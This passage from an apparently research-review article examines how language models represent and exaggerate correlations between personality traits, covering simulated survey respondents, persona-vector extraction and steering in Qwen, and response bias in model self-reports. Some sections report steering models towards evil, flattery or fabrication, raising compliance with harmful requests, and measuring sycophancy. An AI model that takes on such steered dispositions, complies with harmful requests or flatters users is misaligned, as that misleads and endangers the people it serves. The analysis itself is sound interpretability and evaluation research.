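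The effect can be even larger between two traits that the model has to predict. Suppose a model is given only each person's conscientiousness score and predicts both how carelessly they work and how willing they are to exploit others. Both predictions then depend on the same number, so the careless people in the simulation will also be the exploitative ones, even if the two traits are barely related in reality.

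The Peking researchers also ran simple prediction methods for comparison. The linear regression in their noise experiment learned its weights only from these 816 people's real answers, and it predicts averages by design. Its slope of 1.55 is within the range of 1.38 to 1.62 for the five language models whose figures the paper lists, so exaggeration of this size can arise without stereotypes or special psychological insight. Adding noise to the regression's predictions lowered the slope because it put back some of the variation that averages leave out.

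Another of their comparisons seems to contradict this explanation. They built a simple predictor that weighted each Big Five answer by how similar in meaning it was to the target question. It also gives fixed answers without noise, but its slope was only 0.99, and the researchers concluded that matching meanings doesn't produce exaggeration. A slope mixes two things, however:

slope = (match between the two patterns) × (spread of the model's correlations / spread of the human ones)

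The match is the square root of R². For the meaning-based predictor, R² was 0.52, so the match was 0.72. Dividing its slope of 0.99 by 0.72 shows that its correlations were 1.37 times as spread out as the human ones. The same calculation for Gemini gives 1.48. The meaning-based predictor exaggerated nearly as much as Gemini did, but often for the wrong pairs of traits. So a slope near or below 1 doesn't always mean that a model's correlations are weak. This also applies to the small models in the Taiwanese study, because they matched the human pattern less well than the large ones.

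The Peking researchers also found that the models with the steepest slopes predicted real people's answers best, and they took this to mean that exaggeration is part of how the models succeed. A simpler reason is that some models' answers contain less random variation, which makes those models both more accurate and more prone to exaggerate, without either causing the other. Adding random variation to a set of guesses divides their accuracy and their correlations with the clues by the same number, so the two should rise and fall in proportion. They did so across five models and three kinds of prompt, with accuracy divided by slope always between 0.26 and 0.28.

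An exaggerated correlation in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that a model has a stereotype, though this doesn't rule one out. A better test would compare the exaggeration across scales. If averaging is the cause, the exaggeration should be worst for the scales that are hardest to predict from the prompt, because those have the lowest R.

### Readings from inside the models

The Taiwanese researchers found a version of the averaging effect when they studied their models' internal activity. They recorded this activity just before a model answered a question, and trained a regression to predict the student's score from it. They then computed correlations between the predicted scores, as they had done with the models' answers.

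All nine models tested this way had slopes between 1.38 and 1.77. The smallest Qwen model had a slope of 1.47, compared with only 0.52 for its answers. This could mean that small models contain a strong, exaggerated picture of human personality but don't express it in their answers.

To check, the researchers generated data with the human correlations built in, added random noise and ran the same kind of regression on it. The slopes were between 1.03 and 1.11 with little noise, and between 1.39 and 1.56 with the most noise. The test used no language model and the data contained no exaggeration, so the regression itself must have pushed the slopes above 1.

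The researchers then estimated how much of each model's slope came from the method and subtracted it. The remainder ranged from about zero for a small Qwen model to 0.66 for the largest. These remainders are rough because the estimate of the noise came from a different analysis. Larger models may still represent the correlations as too strong.

The team also compared the arrangement of trait directions inside each model with the human correlations. The match was 0.66 in the largest Qwen instruct model, but at most 0.14 in the seven base models. The base version of the same Qwen model still exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28. A model can therefore exaggerate them even when this method detects no human-like arrangement of traits inside it.

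### Asking for the correlation directly

Researchers can test what a model has learned about traits without having it simulate anyone. In *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, ordinary people and academic experts to estimate how strongly pairs of personality questions correlate. They also tested PersonalityMap, a neural network built for this purpose.

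Both language models did better than the vast majority of individuals, experts included. But the experts and PersonalityMap beat the language models on most measures when Schoenegger and colleagues took each group's median guess, which cancels out many individual mistakes.

So even these older models guessed which answers go together better than most individual psychologists do. The exaggeration in simulations is therefore probably not due to ignorance. This fits the averaging explanation, in which a model can estimate a correlation well and still produce simulated people who show a much stronger one. However, the models' guesses could be better than other people's and still be too large or too small.

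### When the prompt states the traits

If models exaggerate because they have to guess, they should exaggerate less when the prompt contains the answer. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. In the study, 473 British and American adults completed questionnaires on the Big Five and Need for Cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking hard). They also took two short tests of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer. One question in such tests asks how much dirt there is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. The correct answer is none, but many people multiply and answer 27 cubic feet.

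The researchers then had four models play about 470 characters each, in seven runs. Some runs used the real participants' profiles, and others used artificial profiles with similar statistics. The prompt stated the character's level on each Big Five trait, Need for Cognition and reflection.

People showed a clear correlation for 16 pairs of these measures. Three runs produced enough variation to check all 16. A correlation counts as preserved if it is roughly within 0.12 of the human figure and clearly different from zero. The Claude Sonnet 5 run preserved 11, the Gemini 3.5 Flash run 13 and the DeepSeek V4-Pro run 10. No run reversed a human correlation.

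This result is much closer to human data than the earlier studies' results, but it isn't strong evidence that the models understand personality. The profiles already contained the human correlations, so a model only had to repeat the information about each trait in its prompt.

The models failed most clearly on the two reflection tests, where they had to infer the results. The tests correlate at only 0.36 in people, but at 0.88, 0.97 and 0.92 in the three runs. The prompt gave a single reflection level, and the models seem to have based both guesses on it, which would inflate the correlation.

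Averaging doesn't explain all of the exaggeration. In all four runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation between Need for Cognition and openness was between 0.46 and 0.57, compared with 0.29 in people, even though the prompt stated both traits. Perhaps the model treated enjoying thinking and being open to ideas as nearly the same thing. The three newer runs showed no such exaggeration.

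Weatherhead and colleagues also report one new correlation, between Need for Cognition and agreeableness. It was between 0.22 and 0.28 in three runs that all used the same artificial profiles, while the human figure of 0.08 can't be distinguished from zero. The two runs with real people's profiles gave 0.15 and 0.19, which weren't clearly different from the human figure. Some of the new correlation may therefore come from the profiles rather than the models.

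The models had more trouble simulating hasty people at all. Every character Claude Sonnet 4.6 played got full marks on both reflection tests, even those with the lowest reflection level. In the other three runs, about half or more of the characters got full marks, compared with fewer than 10% of people. In a smaller trial with 150 characters, the newer Claude Fable 5 gave tempting wrong answers at close to the human rate, so this weakness depends on the model.

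Simulated people were also too careful in everyday decisions. In one scenario, a social media video contradicts a doctor's advice about a medicine. Among real participants, 30% planned to consult regulators, journals or official guidance, compared with 70% to 92% of simulated people. A model that can't simulate careless people convincingly is a poor tool for studying which other traits go with carelessness.

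### Dark traits in made-up characters

*The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (de Winter, Driessen and Dodou, 2024) measured antisocial traits, which none of the studies so far did, but its characters were not based on real people. Two of the three researchers also wrote the review of the driving questionnaire discussed earlier.

The researchers had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people, each with an age, a gender, a job and three short phrases of description. One was a 24-year-old graphic designer who "always has her sketchbook at hand". A later version of GPT-4 then rated each character ten times on the Big Five, sensation seeking and the Dark Triad. The questions were in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

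The table sets some of the results beside figures for people from published studies.

| Pair of traits | People | GPT-4's characters | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and psychopathy | −0.46 | −0.40 | Roughly preserved |
| Agreeableness and Machiavellianism | −0.43 | −0.72 | Amplified |
| Agreeableness and narcissism | −0.21 | −0.36 | Amplified |
| Extraversion and narcissism | 0.31 | 0.66 | Amplified |
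| Extraversion and psychopathy | 0.01 | 0.50 | Invented |
| Extraversion and conscientiousness | 0.21 | −0.26 | Reversed |

Conscientiousness and psychopathy correlated at −0.52 in GPT-4's characters, so a character above the median on conscientiousness had about a 33% chance of being above the median on psychopathy. The nearest human benchmark given earlier is the −0.24 correlation between conscientiousness and antisocial behaviour, but antisocial behaviour is a different measure from psychopathy, and psychopathy questionnaires also include questions about recklessness.

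The invented link between extraversion and psychopathy seems to come mostly from sensation seeking, which correlated at 0.59 with extraversion and at 0.68 with psychopathy in GPT-4's ratings. If we control for sensation seeking using partial correlation, the link between extraversion and psychopathy weakens from 0.50 to about 0.17. The link between conscientiousness and psychopathy weakens only from −0.52 to −0.38, so other factors must also contribute to it.

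These characters were an unusual population, averaging 9.7 out of 10 on conscientiousness and close to the minimum on psychopathy. The correlations therefore describe small differences among hard-working, pleasant people rather than how such people differ from villains.

The correlations changed little when de Winter and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "realistic" characters. They changed more when the team asked for characters from films, and the spread of psychopathy scores roughly quadrupled. GPT-4's trait correlations therefore depend on the kind of characters the prompt elicits, and much of what has been written about malice is about film villains.

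The reversed correlation between extraversion and conscientiousness also appears in newer work. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of answers that GPT-4o had generated for a short questionnaire, and had them write a character to fit each set. The models then completed a Big Five questionnaire for their characters. Extraversion correlated with conscientiousness at −0.44 for GPT-4o, −0.68 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −0.62 for the larger of two Llama models, but the correlation was close to zero for the other two models. Some models seem to associate being outgoing with being unreliable, although the human correlation is slightly positive.

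The questionnaire also measured psychoticism, an older trait concept that covers aggression and antisocial behaviour. The researchers expected it to correlate negatively with both conscientiousness and agreeableness. Its correlation with conscientiousness was negative in all five models, ranging from −0.06 in the smaller Llama to −0.57 in the larger one. Its correlation with agreeableness was close to zero in four models and 0.44 in the smaller Llama.

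That is nearly the opposite of the human pattern, in which antisocial behaviour correlates more strongly with low agreeableness than with low conscientiousness. The psychoticism scale's low reliability can't explain the difference, because correcting for it only changes GPT-4o's correlation between psychoticism and agreeableness from −0.05 to −0.08.

A more likely reason is that the models treat psychoticism as unconventionality. Psychoticism correlated with openness at 0.50 to 0.71, and characters with high psychoticism scores often had creative jobs. When Amidei and colleagues changed the answers to give the maximum psychoticism score, the share of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence for such a link in people. Averaging can't explain the link, because there is no real correlation to start from.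 The most plausible source is a stereotype about unconventional people.

### What the studies measured

The table lists which of these studies cover the traits that matter most for the insecure-code result.

| Study | Antisocial traits | Carelessness | Human figures for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Five Dimensions to Many* | None | None | The same 816 people |
| *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* | None | None | The same 272 people |
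| Weatherhead and colleagues | None | Partly, through hasty answers to puzzles | 473 people |
| de Winter and colleagues | Dark Triad | None | Published studies of other people |
| Amidei and colleagues | Psychoticism | None | None |

All five include conscientiousness, but low conscientiousness is only loosely related to the kinds of carelessness described earlier. The reflection tests, which come closest to measuring whether someone stops to check, correlate with conscientiousness at only 0.09 in people. In the three runs that could be compared, the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.13, so these models didn't make less conscientious characters hastier thinkers.

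The two studies with the best human data leave out antisocial traits, and the two that include them have no matching human participants. To test whether models exaggerate the link between carelessness and malice, researchers would need to measure both in the same real people and then have a model predict one from the other.

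## Which traits lie close together inside a model?

In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small model that researchers have mapped in most detail, traits mostly lie close together when people believe they go together. Some of these beliefs are accurate. The model's direction for calm lies close to its direction for dependable, and calm people tend to be more conscientious. But its direction for outgoing lies close to its direction for careless, even though outgoing people are slightly more conscientious than others. Closeness also doesn't reliably predict how the model behaves, since pushing it hard towards nervous makes it only a little more careless.

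### How to extract a trait direction

As a model writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, each list has 3,584 numbers. The usual way to find a trait direction among them comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025). Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, applied it to the Big Five. For carelessness, the steps are:

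1. Another language model writes five pairs of opposed instructions, one telling the model to be careless and the other telling it not to be. It also writes 40 questions that careless and careful people would answer differently.
2. The model answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, while the researchers record the activity in its layers. They keep the other half for testing.
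3. The researchers average the activity over all the careless answers, and separately over all the careful ones.
4. They subtract one average from the other:

direction for careless = average activity in careless answers − average activity in careful answers

The direction includes every difference between the two sets of answers, whether or not it has to do with carelessness, while anything they share, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out. If the careless answers are also more cheerful, the direction will partly represent cheerfulness.

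Researchers test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activity as it writes. When Anthropic's team steered two models towards evil, flattery or making up facts, the models' answers showed more of that trait.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extended the method to 53 traits in two models. One, gpt-oss-20b, refused to produce evil answers when the instructions contained the word "evil", so the researchers had no such answers to average. They instead used a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model. Safety training can therefore make the most antisocial traits the hardest to map.

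Other teams have found that trait directions overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that agreeableness and openness overlap, among other pairs, and that removing the overlaps made steering much weaker. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies interference between traits as the main obstacle to steering several at once.

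### What a cosine measures

The standard measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. To compute it, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both directions:

cosine = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. At 0.75, the angle between them is about 41 degrees.

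Two random directions in a 3,584-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. The next study shows that trait directions are much closer together than that.

### 77 million ratings of fictional characters

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, by Yilin Geng and three colleagues, makes the broadest comparison with human judgement. Its human data come from a website where volunteers rate fictional characters on sliders between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. About 3.4 million people have contributed 77 million ratings. The researchers averaged each character's ratings on each scale, then correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. The correlation between diligent–lazy and cruel–kind, for example, measures how much the characters people rate as lazier also tend to be rated as crueler.

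For the model's side, the researchers had Qwen play the characters with the most extreme ratings on each scale. To get cunning answers, for instance, they told it that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, known for being cunning. Qwen then described what it would do in ten situations, and the researchers subtracted its average activity for one end of the scale from its average activity for the other. They used characters because Qwen often failed to act out harmful traits when the instructions named only the trait.

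The method gave usable directions for 385 scales, which form 73,920 pairs. The similarities between the model's directions correlated at 0.77 with the human figures. Some of that correlation comes from near-synonyms, which are easy to match. Without pairs from the same group of near-synonyms, the correlation was still 0.71 across the remaining 79% of pairs. The match was best for scales with a clear meaning, such as empath–psychopath, and poor for odd ones such as Coke–Pepsi.

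The choice of characters could also have inflated the match, because the researchers picked them using the same human ratings. They used 877 characters to fill 3,850 places, so each character appeared in about four scales on average. If the same villain is used for both cruel and ambitious, the two directions will be similar for the same reason that the human ratings are. On 220 scales that allowed a comparison, the match was 0.78 with characters and 0.64 without them, so most of the match doesn't depend on the characters.

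The human data in this study are people's impressions of fictional characters. A screenwriter may make a villain both cold and meticulous because it suits the plot, and viewers infer the villain's other traits from their implicit personality theory. When Geng and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, both produced almost identical patterns (0.998). This agreement shows that people share these impressions, but it doesn't show that the impressions are true of real people. The match with Qwen is therefore evidence only that the model has learned people's beliefs.

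The match of 0.77 also doesn't show whether the model exaggerates the similarities between traits, because doubling them all would leave the match unchanged.

The directions also seem to capture how characters talk more than what they are like. The researchers used them to score 256 other characters from their quoted lines, and the scores typically correlated at 0.33 with human ratings. Aladdin scored as studious and disciplined because of his clever talk, although viewers see him as a goof-off. Denny Crane, the absent-minded lawyer in *Boston Legal*, scored as focused and precise because he speaks confidently. A careless person who sounds sure of himself could easily score as careful.

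### Diligence, cruelty and rules

Two axes account for 59% of the variation among Qwen's 385 directions. The first accounts for 37% and is about competence, including knowledgeable–ignorant, vague–precise and diligent–lazy. The second accounts for 22% and is about warmth, including friendly–unfriendly, forgiving–vengeful and cruel–kind. These axes resemble the intellectual and social dimensions from the 1968 word-sorting study described earlier.

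The method that finds these axes always makes them perpendicular. Diligent–lazy is among the clearest examples of the competence axis, and cruel–kind is among the clearest of the warmth axis, so laziness and cruelty seem to be largely separate in Qwen. That is roughly what we would hope for, since conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at only 0.27 in people. But a scale that lies mainly along one axis can still lie partly along the other, and the paper gives no figure for this pair.

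None of the scales the paper names is plainly about following rules. The closest evidence comes from two other analyses of the same website's character ratings, *Ousiometrics* (2021) and *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (2026). They describe three main dimensions in the ratings, which run from fool to hero, angel to demon, and traditionalist to adventurer. People evidently don't generally see unconventional characters as wicked, which fits the earlier evidence that rule-breaking is antisocial mainly when the rule protects somebody. However, being traditional is not the same as obeying rules, and these dimensions describe the human ratings, not the model.

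Because a few axes dominate, Qwen's directions are spread over the equivalent of only about five dimensions (5.16 by the researchers' measure). If the directions have similar lengths, the typical size of a cosine between two of them is

1 / √5.16 ≈ 0.44

A cosine of 0.6 between two trait directions in this model is above average but not extraordinary, although it would be very unlikely between two random directions.

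### Calm, careless and outgoing

Feng and colleagues extracted directions for both ends of each Big Five trait from the same layer of the same version of Qwen. They describe the directions as approximately orthogonal (close to right angles), but some cosines are far from zero. The table compares four of these cosines with the human correlations given earlier. The signs of the human correlations are adjusted to match the table's labels, so a negative correlation between neuroticism and conscientiousness appears as a positive one between calm and dependable.

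| Pair | Cosine in Qwen | Correlation in people | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | 0.45 | Same sign, possibly amplified |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | −0.45 | Same sign, possibly amplified |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | 0.45 | Same sign, possibly amplified |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | −0.21 | Reversed |

The top three rows are nearly the same finding about the link between neuroticism and conscientiousness, because calm is the opposite of nervous and dependable is the opposite of careless. The human figure comes from the managers' questionnaires described earlier, and their ratings at work gave a weaker link. The model's link has the right sign and looks stronger, but a cosine and a correlation are on different scales, so it is a guess that the model amplifies the link.

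The link between outgoing and careless is harder to explain away, because the relation in Qwen is the reverse of the one in people. None of the four links looks strictly invented, because each pair of traits is at least weakly related in people.

### Stereotypes, prompts or the model's default character?

Feng and colleagues attribute the cosines to linguistic patterns and cultural stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that a calm person is steady and reliable. That is plausible, but the instructions used to extract the directions could also produce these cosines.

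Their definition of careless is mild, describing someone who is spontaneous, flexible, comfortable with improvisation and less concerned with details. Their outgoing person is energetic and talkative. A breezy, chatty answer would fit both descriptions, so the subtraction would put breeziness into both directions. A definition based on negligence, such as ignoring a known danger, might produce a direction much further from the outgoing one.

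The researchers tried four models for writing the instructions, and the resulting directions all steered well, with average scores from 8.9 to 9.6 out of 10. They did not use this test to check whether the cosines between directions stayed the same from one writer model to another. There is reason to expect some change, because when Geng and colleagues extracted the same trait with different pairs of characters, the resulting directions typically had a similarity of only 0.60. Averaging over more characters made the directions more stable.

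The model's default character is another possible explanation. Without any steering, Qwen scored 96 out of 100 for calm and 94 for dependable, but only 13 for nervous and 3 for careless. Instructions to be nervous or careless therefore both move it away from its usual manner, and the two directions may share a component that means "less like the assistant". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports this idea by linking the default assistant persona to a direction of its own. Zeng and colleagues also found that models show a set of approved traits by default. A psychologist judged 7 of 17 ways of treating patients to be desirable. Six of those were defaults in both models, and none of the ten undesirable ones was.

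Language models may also group traits by how good they sound, as human raters do, which would put "calm" near "dependable". Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, used a language model to group 2,818 trait adjectives by similarity of meaning. The tightest group mixed words such as "unlovable", "incompetent" and "unattractive", which have little in common except that they are unflattering. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* got a tidier result from the probabilities that a model assigns to trait adjectives, recovering five factors that resemble the Big Five.

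Shared desirability can't explain why outgoing lies close to careless, because most people consider only outgoing a compliment. The stereotype explanation has independent support from the studies in the previous section, which used different prompts and didn't extract directions. In those studies, GPT-4 and several other models also made outgoing characters less conscientious. The link between outgoing and careless therefore probably reflects something the models learned, even if the mild definition of careless strengthened it in Qwen. A stereotype, the default character and shared desirability all predict the same result for calm and dependable, so the cosine alone can't show which is responsible.

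Researchers could tell these explanations apart by extracting each direction with many independently written prompts, and by having the model play characters at both ends of every scale so that neither end is the default assistant. If the cosines stayed similar after both changes, the prompts and the default character would be unlikely causes.

### Why a cosine is not a correlation

A correlation across people and the cosine between two trait directions are easy to confuse because their formulas are almost the same. The correlation compares two lists with one number per person, while the cosine compares two lists with one number per dimension of the model's activity and doesn't involve a population of people, real or simulated.

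To get a correlation from a model, we need many personas, each with a score on both traits. Suppose that a persona's score is how far its activity lies along the trait's direction. Then the correlation depends on how the personas are spread out as well as on the angle between the directions. If S is the table of variances and covariances of the personas' activity, then

r = (u · Sv) / √[(u · Su) × (v · Sv)]

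This equals the cosine for every pair of directions only if the personas vary equally in all directions.

Two traits can be correlated even when their directions are at right angles, with a cosine of 0. If the personas vary twice as much along the line halfway between the two directions as they do across it, the traits correlate at 0.6, because most of the differences between personas involve both traits rising or falling together. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 can also give a correlation of 0, if the personas vary twice as much across the halfway line as along it.

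This difference may help explain why one base model in the Taiwanese study exaggerated the human correlations even though its trait directions were arranged in a way that barely resembled them. It also means we shouldn't put a cosine into Dunlap's formula. A cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable doesn't mean that a calm persona has a 77% chance of being more dependable than most.

### Does moving along one direction change the other trait?

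Steering can show whether the closeness of two traits inside a model affects its behaviour. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen towards nervousness and had another model score its answers for nervousness and carelessness.

| Strength of steering towards nervous | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

The carelessness score rose, as the positive cosine suggests, but by much less than we might expect. If the two directions are about equally long, moving two units towards nervous also moves the model 2 × 0.60 = 1.2 units towards careless. Steering one unit directly towards careless raised the careless score to 84. The nervous direction must therefore contain something that counteracts the carelessness, perhaps the worry that makes anxious people double-check everything.

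Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, ran a broader test on 13 models. They steered each model towards and away from every Big Five trait and tracked the other four. They compared the results with a theory in which agreeable people tend to be conscientious and neurotic people tend to be neither. A pair of traits passed only if all four correlations, from steering each trait up and down, had the expected sign. If the signs were random and independent, a pair would pass in about one model in 16.

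Agreeableness and conscientiousness passed in ten of the 13 models. Steering these models to be kinder usually makes them more diligent too, and vice versa. Neuroticism and conscientiousness passed in only one, although a few models gave no usable result for that pair. The strong link between calm and dependable in Qwen 2.5 may therefore not carry over to behaviour in other models.

Blas and colleagues scored answers with simple text classifiers that respond mainly to style, so a warm, polite answer may score as conscientious whatever the model does. The human pattern in the theory is also disputed. Replication Index's *when personality psychologists are high* (2019), by a researcher who studies halo effects, reports trouble finding this cluster of traits in some datasets.

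Feng and colleagues also measured how often Qwen complied with harmful requests from a standard safety test. Unsteered, it complied with 25.3% of them. Steering it towards carelessness raised this to 29.1%, a small change given that its careless score rose from 3 to 84. Steering it towards inventiveness raised compliance slightly more, to 29.8%, so carelessness was not especially dangerous. Steering it towards self-interest barely changed compliance, but it also barely made the model more self-interested, so this result is weak evidence about selfishness.

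Steering Qwen towards nervous lowered its compliance to 21.1%. We might have expected a small increase, because nervous lies close to careless in Qwen and steering towards careless makes the model more compliant.

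## Do a model's own questionnaire answers show how its traits are related?

A model's questionnaire answers about itself are poor evidence of how its traits are related. Scores differ between models largely because of answering habits, such as agreeing with statements regardless of their content, which can make unrelated traits correlate. The scores also mostly fail to predict what models do. Answers to questions about one specific behaviour predict that behaviour better, at least within a single conversation.

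### One model, many answers

In the simulation studies described earlier, researchers prompted a model to play different people, and each simulated person provided one pair of scores. A model that answers as itself provides only one pair, which is not enough to compute a correlation. Researchers therefore ask the same model many times or ask many models, but neither method gives a correlation across people.

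Repeated runs of one model differ only because of random sampling and small changes to the prompt or settings, so comparing them is more like comparing one manager's answers at different times than comparing many managers. A correlation across models partly reflects how companies build them. If the companies that train hardest for politeness also train hardest for thoroughness, polite models will tend to be thorough, even if neither trait affects the other inside any model.

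*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) treated each model as a population. The study collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, varying how random the output was, and compared them with answers from 365 British adults. The table gives the correlations between Honesty-Humility and four dark traits for the people and two of the models.

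| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 |

GPT-3.5 reversed the human correlations, while GPT-4 seems to have reproduced a weak version of them. But the four correlations are almost identical within each model, whereas in people they range from −0.33 to −0.57. This suggests that one habit of answering moved all four dark scores together. A factor analysis of the HEXACO answers also suggests this. In both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, so it grouped them by wording more than by subject. GPT-4's negative correlations are therefore weak evidence that it links honesty with kindness as people do.

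### Agreeing with everything

Suppose three models have no character and differ only in how readily they agree with statements, which they rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers measure conscientiousness with "I check my work". They can measure dishonesty either with "I would lie to get ahead" or by subtracting the answer to "I treat people fairly" from 6.

| Model's habit | Conscientiousness | Dishonesty, from "I would lie" | Dishonesty, from "I treat people fairly" |
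|---|---|---|---|
| Tends to disagree | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tends to agree | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Conscientiousness and dishonesty correlate at 1 when dishonesty is scored from the statement about lying, but at −1 when it is scored from the one about fairness. If the two dishonesty scores are averaged, every model gets a 3 and the correlation disappears.

Psychologists call such a habit a response bias. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured it in 56 models and 20,993 people, using a Big Five questionnaire of 300 statements. About half the statements for each trait are reversed. For neuroticism, for example, "I worry about things" is an ordinary statement and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. If t is a respondent's true level of the trait and b is their response bias, then on a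 five-point scale

average answer to ordinary statements = t + b

average answer to reversed statements = 6 − t + b

Differences in the trait push the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them the same way. If ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, then the share of the differences that comes from bias is

share due to bias = (1 + ρ) / 2

For conscientiousness, ρ was −0.74 in people and 0.64 in models, so bias accounted for 13% of the differences between people and 82% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, bias's share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models.

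We can use the same equations to estimate the false correlation this bias could create. Suppose two questionnaires measure unrelated traits, contain only ordinary statements and are long enough for random error to average out. Each score is then the trait plus the same bias, t₁ + b and t₂ + b. If both traits vary equally, the correlation between the scores equals the share of their variance due to bias. That would be 0.82 for these models, so a model above the median on one trait would have an 81% chance of being above the median on the other. In people the false correlation would be 0.13. The figure for models is probably too high for two very different questionnaires, because Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is less consistent across different types of test.

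Bias also makes poor questionnaires look reliable. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' answers were highly consistent, which psychologists normally take as a sign that a test measures one trait. On balanced tests, that consistency fell to about zero.

Most of the 56 models were fairly small, and five answered every statement with the same number. Removing those five weakened the pattern but didn't reverse it. The ten commercial models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, were less biased. On conscientiousness and agreeableness, their typical bias was no larger than the median person's. Questionnaires may therefore work better on the strongest models, but ten are too few to show how their traits correlate.

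### Giving the admirable answer

Balanced questionnaires still leave some bias. If training has pushed a model towards admirable answers, it will score higher on every desirable trait, as a person who wants to look good would. In the equations above, this appears as a real difference in traits.

A lean towards admirable answers makes traits correlate only if some models lean further than others. Models are likely to differ in this way before and after post-training.

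In *The Personality Illusion*, researchers gave six base models and their post-trained versions a Big Five questionnaire and a questionnaire on self-regulation (controlling oneself in pursuit of goals). In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness clearly predicted self-regulation. After post-training, all five traits did, with neuroticism as the only negative predictor. A growing preference for good-sounding answers would explain this change better than a more human-like character would. Most of these links also exist in people, but the strongest predictor was extraversion, with a coefficient nearly twice that of conscientiousness, and in people the evidence on extraversion and self-regulation is mixed.

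The broadest survey, *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), tested 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the Big Five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, which makes them nearly interchangeable. In people, by comparison, conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate at 0.27. Post-training shifted the scores towards desirable traits, so a preference for admirable answers is a plausible cause of these high correlations, though a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements could contribute.

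Some of the statements also make little sense for a model, such as "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs Aren't Human*). The survey found that the original statements could not describe models adequately, but versions rewritten for models could. Even so, the rewritten questionnaire didn't recover five separate traits.

A model's answers may also reflect familiarity with the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that most of the models it examined had learned widely used questionnaires, including one for the Big Five and one for the Dark Triad. A model that has learned which statements measure the same trait could give human-looking answers from that alone.

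### Do the answers predict behaviour?

If self-reported traits were real, they should predict what a model does. The team behind *The Personality Illusion* tested this in 12 post-trained models, each under three system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repeated runs. They took five measures of behaviour:

- **Risk-taking:** how many of 32 face-down cards the model turns over when bad cards cost points and end the game.
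- **Stereotyping:** how one-sidedly it assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to Black or White people.
- **Overconfidence:** how far its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy on factual questions.
- **Inconsistency:** how much its confidence changes when it sees its own answer again.
- **Sycophancy:** whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagrees.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. For example, across all 12 models, higher self-reported conscientiousness went with more overconfidence, while human research predicts less. The largest Qwen model was an exception: 82% of all its links, significant or not, had the human direction. The shares for GPT-4o (68%) and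 Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64%) could have arisen by chance.

The researchers also told the models to be agreeable. The models then described themselves as far more agreeable, but their sycophancy hardly changed. So a large change in self-description can come with almost no change in a behaviour that agreeableness is supposed to affect. The instruction may still have worked, because a kind person can disagree about a moral dilemma.

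Tests of more clearly antisocial attitudes have the same problem. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and sometimes correlated negatively with it.

A model's preference for certain answer labels can distort behavioural tests too. If the risky choice in a gambling task is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker. Meyer and colleagues found that the models' apparent consistency disappeared on balanced behavioural tasks, just as it did on balanced questionnaires. So some of the mismatch between self-report and behaviour may come from poor measures of behaviour.

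### A questionnaire made for models

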